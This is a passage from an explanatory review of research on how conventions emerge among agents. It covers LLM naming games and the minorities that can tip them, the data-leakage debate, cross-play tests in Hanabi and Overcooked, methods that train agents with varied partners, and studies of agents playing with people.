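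They traced how it arose in Llama 3.1 with only the letters Q and M. On the first move agents chose M 50.8% of the time. After a success they almost always repeated their letter, and after a failure they almost always switched to their partner's. On the second move the split was still statistically even. On the third, M led with 56.3%. The imbalance came from how agents handled conflicting memories:

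| Two failures in a row | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | M 84.8% of the time |
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | Q 45.1% of the time |

The second history is the first with the letters swapped, so an unbiased agent would choose Q in the second case as often as it chose M in the first. Testing only the first move could not have revealed this difference. The agents break the symmetry between the labels, which other-play does not allow, and the group's interactions then magnify the effect.

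To measure tipping points, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the group ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 condition to 67% in one Llama 2 condition. The letter that groups usually settled on when starting fresh was also harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the other letter even without committed agents. The 2% and 67% figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions, and 2% of 48 is a single agent.

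Bin Tareaf repeated the naming game with twelve smaller open models and found thresholds that also fell outside the human range. He could estimate a threshold for seven models. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the name in two of them, and the other five required 30% or more. In two other models, no minority he tried, up to 40%, overturned the name, and two never formed a convention in the standard version of the game.

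Bin Tareaf also followed one run of the model Qwen3-32B in detail. All 24 agents had settled on a name when six of them began to insist on another. After 162 interactions, about 13 or 14 per agent, the new name had completely replaced the old one. The transcript shows that the six never changed their choice, while each mismatch gave an ordinary agent a reason to change its own. He presents the run as an illustration, chosen because it ended in a takeover. It shows the mechanism clearly, but the estimates across many runs are a better guide to how large a minority must be to replace a convention.

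### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these results may not be spontaneous. They say the program keeps only the last matched name after a success, which makes agreement close to automatic. More generally, they argue that models were probably trained on the research on coordination games and may reproduce its findings instead of forming a convention through play.

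To test the second point, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that disguising the labels would not help, because a model can recognise the game's structure, and that the cleanest test would be a game no model has seen.

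Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the updating rule as part of the standard naming game. They point out that quick agreement within pairs makes agreement across a group harder, since different pairs settle on different names. When they asked the models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. A model that interprets the prompt this way is not following a script for how populations converge. If agents kept the first name that succeeded, as the models had recommended, the group would stay divided.

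Their remaining arguments concern results that the script leaves out. An agent that knows a group will agree still doesn't know which of ten equivalent letters the group will choose. A player who knows to keep to an established choice has no reason to give in to a minority, and the theory of coordination games does not predict that Llama 3.1 groups will switch from one letter to another unprompted.

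The two sides are partly answering different questions. The models almost certainly learned in training to repeat what worked and to copy a partner after a failure. The classical game shows that this habit is enough to produce consensus even among agents that were never trained on text, so consensus alone is weak evidence of anything new. The specific conventions that won and the tipping points are harder to attribute to memorised studies, but they could still reflect other things the models learned in training, such as an association between certain letters and first choices.

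Bin Tareaf's experiments separate some of these possibilities. When all agents saw the ten names in the same order, six of his twelve models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point his measure could detect. In the five of these whose early play he could inspect, agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions, so they had nothing to negotiate. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, the same five models still converged on the same name but took 75 to 129 interactions. They evidently shared a preference for the name as well as for its position. A model's ability to identify the experiment when asked did not predict its behaviour.

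The original experiment shuffled its lists, which rules out an effect of position there, and two of its models made balanced first choices, so those two probably had no simple shared preference. Bin Tareaf's result still shows that fast agreement is weak evidence of negotiation. Small changes in wording also mattered in his tests. Presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero.

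### Group size and predetermined winners

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the original team, examines how the outcome changes with group size. Running thousands of model agents is expensive, so the researchers first recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in a pair, such as "short" and "tall", after every possible memory. Simulated agents then chose words with those probabilities.

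Interaction could strengthen or reverse an initial preference, or create a preference where there was none. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", for instance, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". As groups grew, the favoured word won more often. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, then 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as size increased. Above some size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one model and word pair and around 10,000 for another.

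Luck explains the difference. If 24 agents each chose M with the 56.3% probability found in the earlier experiment, Q would still be ahead about a fifth of the time, and an early lead tends to grow. Among 1,000 agents that would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. For an unlimited population, Flint and colleagues describe the change with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

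Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory holds history k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term represents agents leaving history k, and the second represents those arriving. No random term remains, so a population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that such an outcome is no longer a norm. For a regularity to be a norm, they require that similar communities under similar conditions can end up with different ones. The original 24-agent groups met this requirement, though only weakly because of their bias. Groups above the critical size do not meet it, since a new run cannot produce another result. A rival word does not count as an alternative if no group ever reaches it from the usual start, even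 if it would be stable once everyone used it.

The same reasoning would deny that the outcome is a convention, but it is one by Lewis's definition and by the one used here, even though it did not arise by chance. Lewis asks whether people would also have reason to keep to the alternative if everyone else did, and here they would, because the scoring rewards a match on either word equally. The doubtful cases are the Llama groups that drift away from a word everyone is using, because the alternative would not have worked in practice for those agents. Anagnou and Salge's test covers something that Lewis's leaves out, and is more useful for predicting what a large population will do.

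### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

Passaro and colleagues placed agents with the same recorded probabilities on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members. For three of the four models, agreement came fastest when any agent could meet any other. It took up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four neighbours. In two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, a sparse network changed which word won. For example, groups of GPT-4o agents chose "tall" when any agent could meet any other, but nearly always chose "short" when each had four neighbours.

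Fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. Large Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully mixed, but they agreed in every run on the two networks where agents had similar, small numbers of neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, the agreement disappeared. The human groups of 2015 failed to agree on a comparable sparse network, but people can play only a limited number of rounds, whereas these simulations allowed up to 100,000.

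A minority's ability to overturn a convention also depends on its members' positions in the network. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a name was 3% if they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% if scattered at random and 35% if they occupied the least-connected positions. A threshold measured in a fully mixed group can therefore be much higher than the share needed when committed agents are well connected.

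The effect of memory depends on the network. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to three others, using ten letters as the possible names. The "centralised" networks had clusters of agents with few links between them, while in the "decentralised" ones any agent could reach any other in a few steps.

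| | Memory of 2 interactions | Memory of 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised:** successful matches at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| **Centralised:** successful matches at the end | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| **Decentralised:** interactions until the number of names settled | 419 | 615 |
| **Centralised:** interactions until the number of names settled | 926 | 190 |

Longer memory left more names in use on both kinds of network. In the clustered networks, it made groups settle sooner, but on several local names instead of one. Agents that linked two clusters matched least often because their neighbours on either side used different names. Employees in Weber and Camerer's merged firms faced a similar problem after the merger.

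The randomness with which a model picks its words also affects how quickly agents agree. When De Nobili and colleagues let a model decide whether a listener accepted a name, raising the randomness slowed agreement among Llama agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents. At the lowest setting, Phi-3 agents often refused names they already had and accumulated about 34 names each. The refusals may be partly due to the prompt, which asked whether to "add" the name to the list, since "no" is a sensible answer if the name is already there.

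### What a choice from a list leaves out

With a fixed list of names, researchers can count exactly who uses which name and repeat the game thousands of times. They could hardly have measured tipping points or the effect of group size any other way. The drawback is that every player knows all the candidates from the start, so a committed minority only has to make its name the more frequent one. It does not have to teach anyone what the name means, because the letters used as names in the language-model games refer to nothing.

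The agents also cannot explain, question or amend a name, which is mostly how the tangram pairs settled on theirs. Their memories don't record which partner made which choice, so an agent has to treat all its partners as one group. It could not keep one name for an old partner and another for a new one, even if that would improve its score. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule of this kind described their agents well. Under the rule, an agent expects the next partner to do what recent partners did and chooses the name with the best expected score. The naming game therefore cannot show whether language models form anything like a conceptual pact.

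In *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Smith (2012) had small groups communicate by drawing and repeatedly replaced the most experienced member with a newcomer. The drawings became simpler with use and lost their resemblance to what they stood for, until experienced members of one group could not understand another group's drawings. Newcomers had to learn what the drawings meant, but they did so and kept using them after the people who invented them had left.

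## Tests that pair separately trained agents with each other

The newcomers in Caldwell and Smith's groups learned the local drawings while they played, but a game-playing agent usually finishes its training before it meets a new partner. Unless it practiced adjusting to different partners during training, it plays with a stranger just as it played with a copy of itself.

Researchers record the results in a cross-play matrix. They run one training method several times and give each run a row and a column. The entry in row i and column j is the average score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of all the other entries is the method's cross-play score. The matrix below is for four imaginary runs of the bulb game. In runs 1 and 2 a lit bulb means a cat, and in runs 3 and 4 it means a dog.

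| | Bob from run 1 | Bob from run 2 | Bob from run 3 | Bob from run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice from run 1** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 2** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 3** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Alice from run 4** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal entries average 10, and the other twelve average (4 × 10 − 8 × 10)/12, or about −3.3. This average doesn't show that the runs fall into two groups whose members work together perfectly, so the pattern of the matrix matters too.

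### Hanabi: from collapse to near agreement

For the first Hanabi matrices, Bard and colleagues took the ten best two-player agents from 50 runs of a learning method called ACHA, added their best Rainbow agent, and had every pairing play 1,000 games. Each agent averaged 20 or more with its own copy. Scores fell sharply with almost all other partners, and some agents scored close to zero with every partner except their own copy. These averages count a lost game as zero. Agents from different runs used hints differently. One ACHA agent used colour hints to show that its partner could discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. In four-player games, replacing just one of four identical players with an agent from another run lowered the score.

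Later comparisons usually start from the twelve self-play agents that Hu and colleagues (2020) trained. Hu and colleagues tried two remedies on them: other-play with the 120 colour permutations, and an extra training task in which the agent predicted whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or neither for certain. They suggest that the extra task helped because it encouraged agents to act on literal information. The table gives average two-player scores for these agents and for later methods. The last four rows come from Chirra and colleagues, who tested four published agents per method.

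| Method | With its own copy | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.12 | 23.76 |
| Off-belief learning, six levels, newer version | 24.35 | 24.32 |
| Newer self-play, weak entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 |
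| Newer self-play, strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 |

The first four rows are not strictly comparable with the last four. The 2020 agents used four network designs, with three runs of each, while the later agents differed only in their random starting points. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent with others that differed from it only in the random starting point, and it averaged 20.99 with them. They had picked that agent for its cross-play score, so the figure overstates how well self-play usually does. Still, it suggests that the differences in network design account for much of the drop to 2.52.

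How well other-play worked also depended on network design. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly after other-play training, while those with more complicated networks developed more varied strategies and did worse together. One of these agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours in training cannot prevent this convention, because the hint means the same thing whatever its colour.

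Off-belief learning removes that kind of code as well. Hu and colleagues (2021) report that first-level agents, which interpret hints literally, scored 20.92 with their own copies. They treat this score as a measure of how well a team can play Hanabi without conventions. By that measure, conventions add about three and a half points to the scores of the best self-play agents. Higher-level agents recovered most of those points with conventions that also emerged in separate runs, so the four-level agents lost only 0.36 points with partners from other runs.

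The strong entropy bonus does slightly better than off-belief learning and is much simpler. Forkel and colleagues used a standard learning method, raised the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, and removed the randomness from the agents after training. They chose 0.05 because it did best in an earlier search, then trained new agents for the final test so that a lucky set of runs could not inflate the result. One two-player run took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

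The difference is larger in bigger teams. Each agent in these cross-play games comes from a different training run, so a team of five has ten pairs that must understand one another's hints. The table compares the two settings for one network design.

| Players | Weak bonus: own copies | Weak bonus: other runs | Strong bonus: own copies | Strong bonus: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
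| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The five-player agents needed a weight of 0.08, and a gap of about two points remained. A second network design reduced the gap to 0.14. Each result comes from only four or five runs, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

These scores are stronger evidence than the theorem behind them, which assumes exact, infinitely small training steps. Forkel and colleagues originally claimed a proof for ordinary noisy training too. They withdrew it after finding a mistake, but still believe the claim is true. In practice, how strong the bonus must be also depends on the network. Agents that could remember only their latest observation needed a much stronger bonus, perhaps because each of their hints has to convey more.

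Forkel and colleagues use a version of the bulb game to show how too strong a bonus can do harm. In this version, removing the barrier loses 8 points, and either player can end the game to gain 1 point. Removing the barrier is still the best plan for strangers, since a correct guess then leaves them with 10 − 8 = 2 points. But if Bob always guesses and is right with probability p, removing the barrier earns an average of 20p − 18 points, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 95%. The strong bonus keeps Bob too random for that, so Alice learns to end the game. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents hardly learned to play.

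### What a high or low score means

According to Chirra and colleagues, agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation with strangers. If one company's program for the bulb game always lit the bulb for a cat and another's always lit it for a dog, each would get a perfect cross-play score with other runs of its own method, but the two would score −10 together. Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents come close to a real example. They were nearly alike in every run, yet the best of them lost points in mixed teams, as the ACHA agents did. The score of 24.43 for strongly regularised Hanabi agents likewise shows that their training reliably leads to one way of playing, but researchers need other partners to find out whether an off-belief agent or a person would play well with them.

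A low score is also ambiguous, as *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates with a variant of the bulb game. Alice has several buttons, each controlling two numbered bulbs, one odd and one even. The pet determines whether the odd or the even bulb lights up, whichever button she presses. Bob can therefore always name the pet from the bulb's number, without any agreement about which button to use.

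Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair succeeded together but failed with strangers, because each Alice had settled on certain buttons and her Bob had never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every pet right with all ten Alices. The self-play pairs failed with strangers because they had met too few of the situations a stranger could create, not because their codes conflicted.

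### Overcooked and OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same weakness explained most failures in Overcooked, a kitchen game that many researchers had used to test coordination. To check, they paired agents from ten training runs with one another and collected the game situations that arose. They then trained each agent further with a copy of itself, starting every game from one of these situations. They repeated the process ten times. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not form new conventions with one another.

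| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Strangers had almost no trouble in two of the kitchens. In the other three, varied starting situations cut the gap by roughly half or more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, since both cooks see the whole kitchen and need not tell each other anything. The conclusion is fair for most of the kitchens, but gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained, so strategies may still conflict there. The procedure is also more useful for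 diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because its starting situations came from games among the same separately trained agents that were later paired in the test, and a real stranger would not supply them in advance.

Their replacement, OvercookedV2, gives the cooks something to communicate. Each cook sees only nearby squares, the game picks a recipe at random, and in the main test kitchens only one cook can see which recipe it is. Cooks can lose points for delivering the wrong dish. There are three kinds of test kitchen, each in a simpler and a harder version:

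- In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can pay to press a button that displays it. These are kitchen versions of the bulb game, with the button in place of the barrier.
- The Test-Time kitchens have no such button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to settle on a signal during the game.
- The Demo Cook kitchens have neither. The informed cook can show what to make by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

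Self-play agents got around the missing information with private signals. For example, an agent would leave a particular ingredient on the middle counter, where its partner could see it. An agent from another run could not interpret this signal, and such pairs stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. The table gives average scores over ten runs, published by Gessler and colleagues and reprinted by Chirra and colleagues. Each cell lists the agent's score with its own copy, then its score with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play, described below, is a method of training with varied partners.

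| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
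| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Varied starts had worked very well in the old kitchens, but among the new ones they made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. The informed cook's actions have an obvious meaning there, and unfamiliar situations again seem to have been part of the problem. In the other new kitchens, the agents' signals actually conflicted.

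Other-play agents scored 121 and 175 points with their own copies in the Test-Time kitchens, but did badly with separately trained partners. Gessler and colleagues applied other-play by permuting the ingredients in the recipes. There may be several equally good ways to settle on a signal from feedback, as in the lever game with two rounds, and permuting ingredients would not select one of them. It would also not affect signals that use movement instead of ingredients.

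Gessler and colleagues concluded that the Test-Time kitchens would need new methods that adapt during play. Programs written by language-model coding agents have since done far better in all six kitchens, as a later section describes.

### Training with varied partners

An agent can also prepare for strangers by practising with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains several self-play agents from different random starts and keeps copies of each from earlier in training to stand in for less skilled partners. A new agent then trains with all of them and learns the policy with the best average score. If its network has a memory, the agent can learn to recognise during a game which kind of partner it has and respond accordingly.

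The result depends on which agents are in the collection. Independent self-play runs may produce similar agents, so later methods deliberately make the partners different. TrajeDI rewards agents for producing distinct sequences of play, and MEP rewards variety across the whole collection. LIPO and CoMeDi train partners to do well with copies of themselves and poorly with one another.

*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) creates more varied training partners by relabelling what the agent sees and does. For example, if every driver in the collection stops at red and goes at green, a traffic controller trained with them learns only that code. Swapping the colours that the controller sees, and swapping them back in its actions, makes the same drivers follow the opposite code from the controller's point of view. In Hanabi, the 120 colour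 permutations can turn one partner into as many as 120. Other-play uses the same permutations to stop agents from forming colour codes, whereas this method uses them to give an agent practice in following unfamiliar codes.

Adding relabelled partners to the training collection raised Hanabi scores with unfamiliar teammates by up to 17%. It also helped with teammates trained by other-play, a method not used to train any partner in the collection. The added partners' conventions can only be relabellings of existing ones. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose a check before training, which relabels one agent in each pair and measures how much the pair's score changes on average. If the scores hardly change, the partners don't rely on the labels and relabelling adds little variety.

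A larger collection of invented partners may still not resemble the people or agents a system will actually meet. Chirra and colleagues raise this objection even for tests whose partners were kept out of training. Self-play can also distort the collection, because it finds some conventions more often than others. *ConventionPlay* (2026) demonstrates this with a matching game that has four equally rewarding conventions. One convention includes six interchangeable actions, another includes two, and the remaining two have one each. Self-play mostly found the convention with six actions, so an agent trained on the resulting collection got little practice with the others. Giving all four conventions equal weight in training improved the agent's score by about 40%.

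That gain, though, depends on a test in which partners followed each convention equally often. If real partners also favoured the convention that is easiest to find, equal weights would prepare the agent for the wrong mixture. Someone still has to decide how common each convention is, since this can't be worked out from the game's rules.

### Coordinating through shared attention

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) bases its method, MATE, on how people look at the thing they mean and follow each other's gaze. An attention map gives the weight that a neural network places on each part of an image. A MATE agent receives its partner's latest map along with its own view of the scene. Training combines other-play with an objective that draws the agent's attention towards relevant objects that its partner will soon attend to.

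The simplest test has five cards. After seven preparatory steps, each agent privately picks one, and the agents score only if their choices match. Each agent sees the colours and positions in a different order, so rules such as "take the red one" or "take the leftmost" fail. Two random choices would match a fifth of the time. The agents can use the attention maps to converge on a card during the preparatory steps.

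Of the methods tested, MATE had the highest cross-play score in this game, in a foraging game where both agents had to collect each apple together, and in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. The agents in effect form a convention at test time about which object to act on, but only because both supply their attention maps in the same format. Designers would have to agree on that channel beforehand, and an ordinary stranger would not supply an attention map. Training also requires a program that identifies the relevant objects, and MATE has not been tested in the other OvercookedV2 kitchens.

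### When the partner can adapt too

Fictitious Co-Play and its successors mostly train an agent with partners that never change their convention. The agent learns to follow them, even if their convention is poor and they could have switched to a better one. *ConventionPlay* adds training partners that can adapt within limits:

1. It trains a collection of self-play agents and computes their cross-play matrix. Agents whose rows are alike, because they do well and badly with the same partners, count as following the same convention.
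2. It picks random sets of these conventions, always at least two but never all of them. For each set it trains one agent that can adapt to any convention in the set.
3. It trains the final agent with both the fixed and the partly adaptable partners, without telling it which kind it has.

The final agent learns to probe its partner by first trying a better convention than the one the partner uses. If the partner switches, the pair earns more from then on. Otherwise, the agent adopts the partner's convention. In a 20-round matching game with a partner that always played the least valuable convention, the agent probed for 3 to 6 rounds, while most of the other methods adopted the partner's convention within 1 to 3.

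An example with invented scores shows why probing whether a partner will switch conventions can be worthwhile. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and the partner's convention earns 2 points a round while a better one earns 6. An agent that follows the partner's convention from the start earns 20 × 2 = 40 points. An agent that probes for the first four rounds, earning nothing in them, gets 16 × 2 = 32 points if the partner never switches and 16 × 6 = 96 if it switches after the probing. If p is the chance that the partner can switch, probing earns 32 + 64p points on average, which is more than 40 when p is above one in eight.

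When conventions differ in value, *ConventionPlay* summarises its results as gains of 10–50% with adaptable partners and losses of 0–5% with rigid ones. In the rendezvous task, two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five methods. The table covers the versions of these tasks in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the highest reward the task allows, and the second number in each cell is the best score among the rival methods.

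| Task | Fixed partners | Partly adaptable partners | Hand-written adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 / 37.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 | 17.2 / 15.9 |
| Rendezvous | 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.1 / 53.7 | 36.6 / 27.9 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 / 44.3 | 53.7 / 14.5 | 58.6 / 24.8 |

The last column is the stricter test because the researchers wrote those partners by hand, whereas the partly adaptable test partners were made the same way as the training partners. The advantage persists with the handwritten partners, though it is small in the matching game.

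The losses can also be larger than the summary suggests. When only some of the conventions in Task-Relay were better than others, the *ConventionPlay* agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners, compared with 81.3 for the best rival. Its loss in the matching game was under one point, but this looks small partly because scores are measured against the task's highest possible reward, which most fixed partners make unreachable. Measured against the highest reward possible with each partner, the *ConventionPlay* agent achieved 86% and Fictitious Co-Play 95%.

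Agents in Task-Relay also failed in a way that involved no conflict between conventions. Two agents share one object, and one of them has to begin one of the five methods for building it. An agent trained to follow waits for its partner to begin. If the partner was trained the same way, both repeat actions that don't commit them to any method, and the object never gets built.

The deadlock occurred even when all five methods had the same value. One rival, SyKLRBR, trains agents in levels, each against the levels below. In this version it scored 87.6 with fixed partners but only 8.6 with partly adaptable ones. Its training had included adaptable partners, so including them is not enough to prevent the deadlock. Fictitious Co-Play mostly avoided the deadlock here, scoring 82.7, but fell to 14.5 when the five methods differed in value. *ConventionPlay* scored 83.2 when the values were equal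 and 53.7 when they differed, because its agents had learned to make the first move.

None of the test partners probed in return. If one convention clearly gives the highest reward, two probing agents would probably both steer towards it and agree quickly. If the rewards are equal, each might hold out for a different convention, and neither would have a reason to give in first.

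## Tests of trained agents with people and with records of human play

A person who keeps bumping into an agent in a kitchen game can learn its route and stay out of its way. Tests with people therefore measure how well both partners adjust, while most of the tests between agents measured only how well training had prepared the agents.

### A learned stand-in for people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five Overcooked kitchens. They divided the records in two and trained a network on each half to predict a person's next action, a method called behavioural cloning. They used one clone as the training partner for a new agent and the other as a human proxy in the tests. Clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers had a clone take a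 random action whenever it stayed in one place for three steps.

Self-play agents scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves, and the agent trained with a clone did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one of three kinds of agent, and had them play in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent again had the highest average score. It did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

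Its advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learned to adapt to the self-play agents and the proxy couldn't. In the smallest kitchen, for example, a self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even if someone was standing in it. People noticed this and stayed off the route, in effect adopting the agent's convention. A proxy that cannot adapt in this way makes an inflexible agent look worse than it would be with people.

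The advantage is also less certain than it first appears. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games after noticing that many people were testing the agent or getting in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

It is also unclear whether the agent had learned about people in particular, because training with an erratic clone also exposes an agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this variety was an unlikely explanation, because agents trained in a small population had the same trouble as self-play agents. It now seems more plausible, since Gessler and colleagues later removed much of the cross-play gap in three of these kitchens just by varying the starting situations.

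### Other-play with people

Hu and colleagues tested their other-play agent with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, in random order and without knowing how either worked. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that an unlucky deck would affect both agents equally.

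| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. These averages include the points teams scored before losing their last life and would be much lower if a lost game counted as zero.

The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with other runs of its own method, so its low score with people is an early sign that agents that coordinate well across training runs may not do so with humans. The other-play agent did much better with people, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other-play, because that agent had also learned to predict which of its cards were playable, and the self-play agent came from an earlier paper with a somewhat different training set-up. Each person played only one game with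 each agent, which was not enough to learn much about how it played.

### Varied partners instead of human data

Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with many self-play agents and their earlier versions, using no human records. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested it with 114 people in Overcooked. Each person played 20 one-minute games with partners from every training method, in random order, and earned 10 cents for each dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, which means about 67 dishes per person, or just over three per game. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any of the three other agents, one of which had trained with a model that imitated human play.

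The earlier, less skilled versions of the partners were essential. An agent that trained only with the finished versions averaged 4.7 deliveries with a human proxy, compared with 10.6 for the full method, and it also did much worse with people. Its 32 training partners came from separate runs and could have learned different conventions, so the agent needed practice with partners who played badly as well as with varied conventions.

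Two differences in the agent's behaviour may have helped. It divided its work almost equally between the two cooking pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens. One participant noticed that some partners moved around people while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

People vary in their conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that the convention found by ordinary self-play gave good actions in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. In its Overcooked study, only the agent trained with CoMeDi's deliberately incompatible partners scored above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner.

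A more recent method creates varied partners by giving them places to avoid. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise a training partner for coming near certain states of the game, so it has to find another way to do the job. If r is the normal reward and d is the distance between the current state and a blocked one, the partner receives

r − α × (the sum of 1/(d + ε) over the blocked states).

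The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. Blocking an indispensable state, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and gradually learns to choose harmful blocks less often. The agent that will play with people trains partly with these partners and partly with a copy of itself. It receives the normal reward and is given no information about which states are blocked.

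Forty people played one-minute games with agents trained by state-blocking and other methods, without knowing which method had trained each agent. The state-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens, both with people and with human proxies. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. Kang and colleagues chose their own method's settings separately for each environment but followed the official versions of the other methods, which may have given theirs an advantage. They conclude that their agent adapts its convention to different people. The results are compatible with that, but an agent could also avoid collisions by always taking routes that suit most people.

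### When people's preferences differ from the scores

Strouse and colleagues also asked people, after every two games, which of the last two partners they preferred. People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the agent trained with a clone (p = 0.047). They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to one trained in a population, even though the two had similar numbers of deliveries. Some participants wrote that they liked partners who took on one role and left them the other, or who accepted ingredients they handed over.

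In 2021 Ho Chit Siu and colleagues compared learned and rule-based partners for people in Hanabi. People preferred the rule-based partner, but the teams' scores did not show the same advantage. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger Hanabi study in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another. This time people rated some learned agents above rule-based ones, and agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated. But agents with higher cross-play scores did not reliably get higher ratings, so neither cross-play nor team scores can replace asking people which partners they prefer.

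### Human proxies for Hanabi

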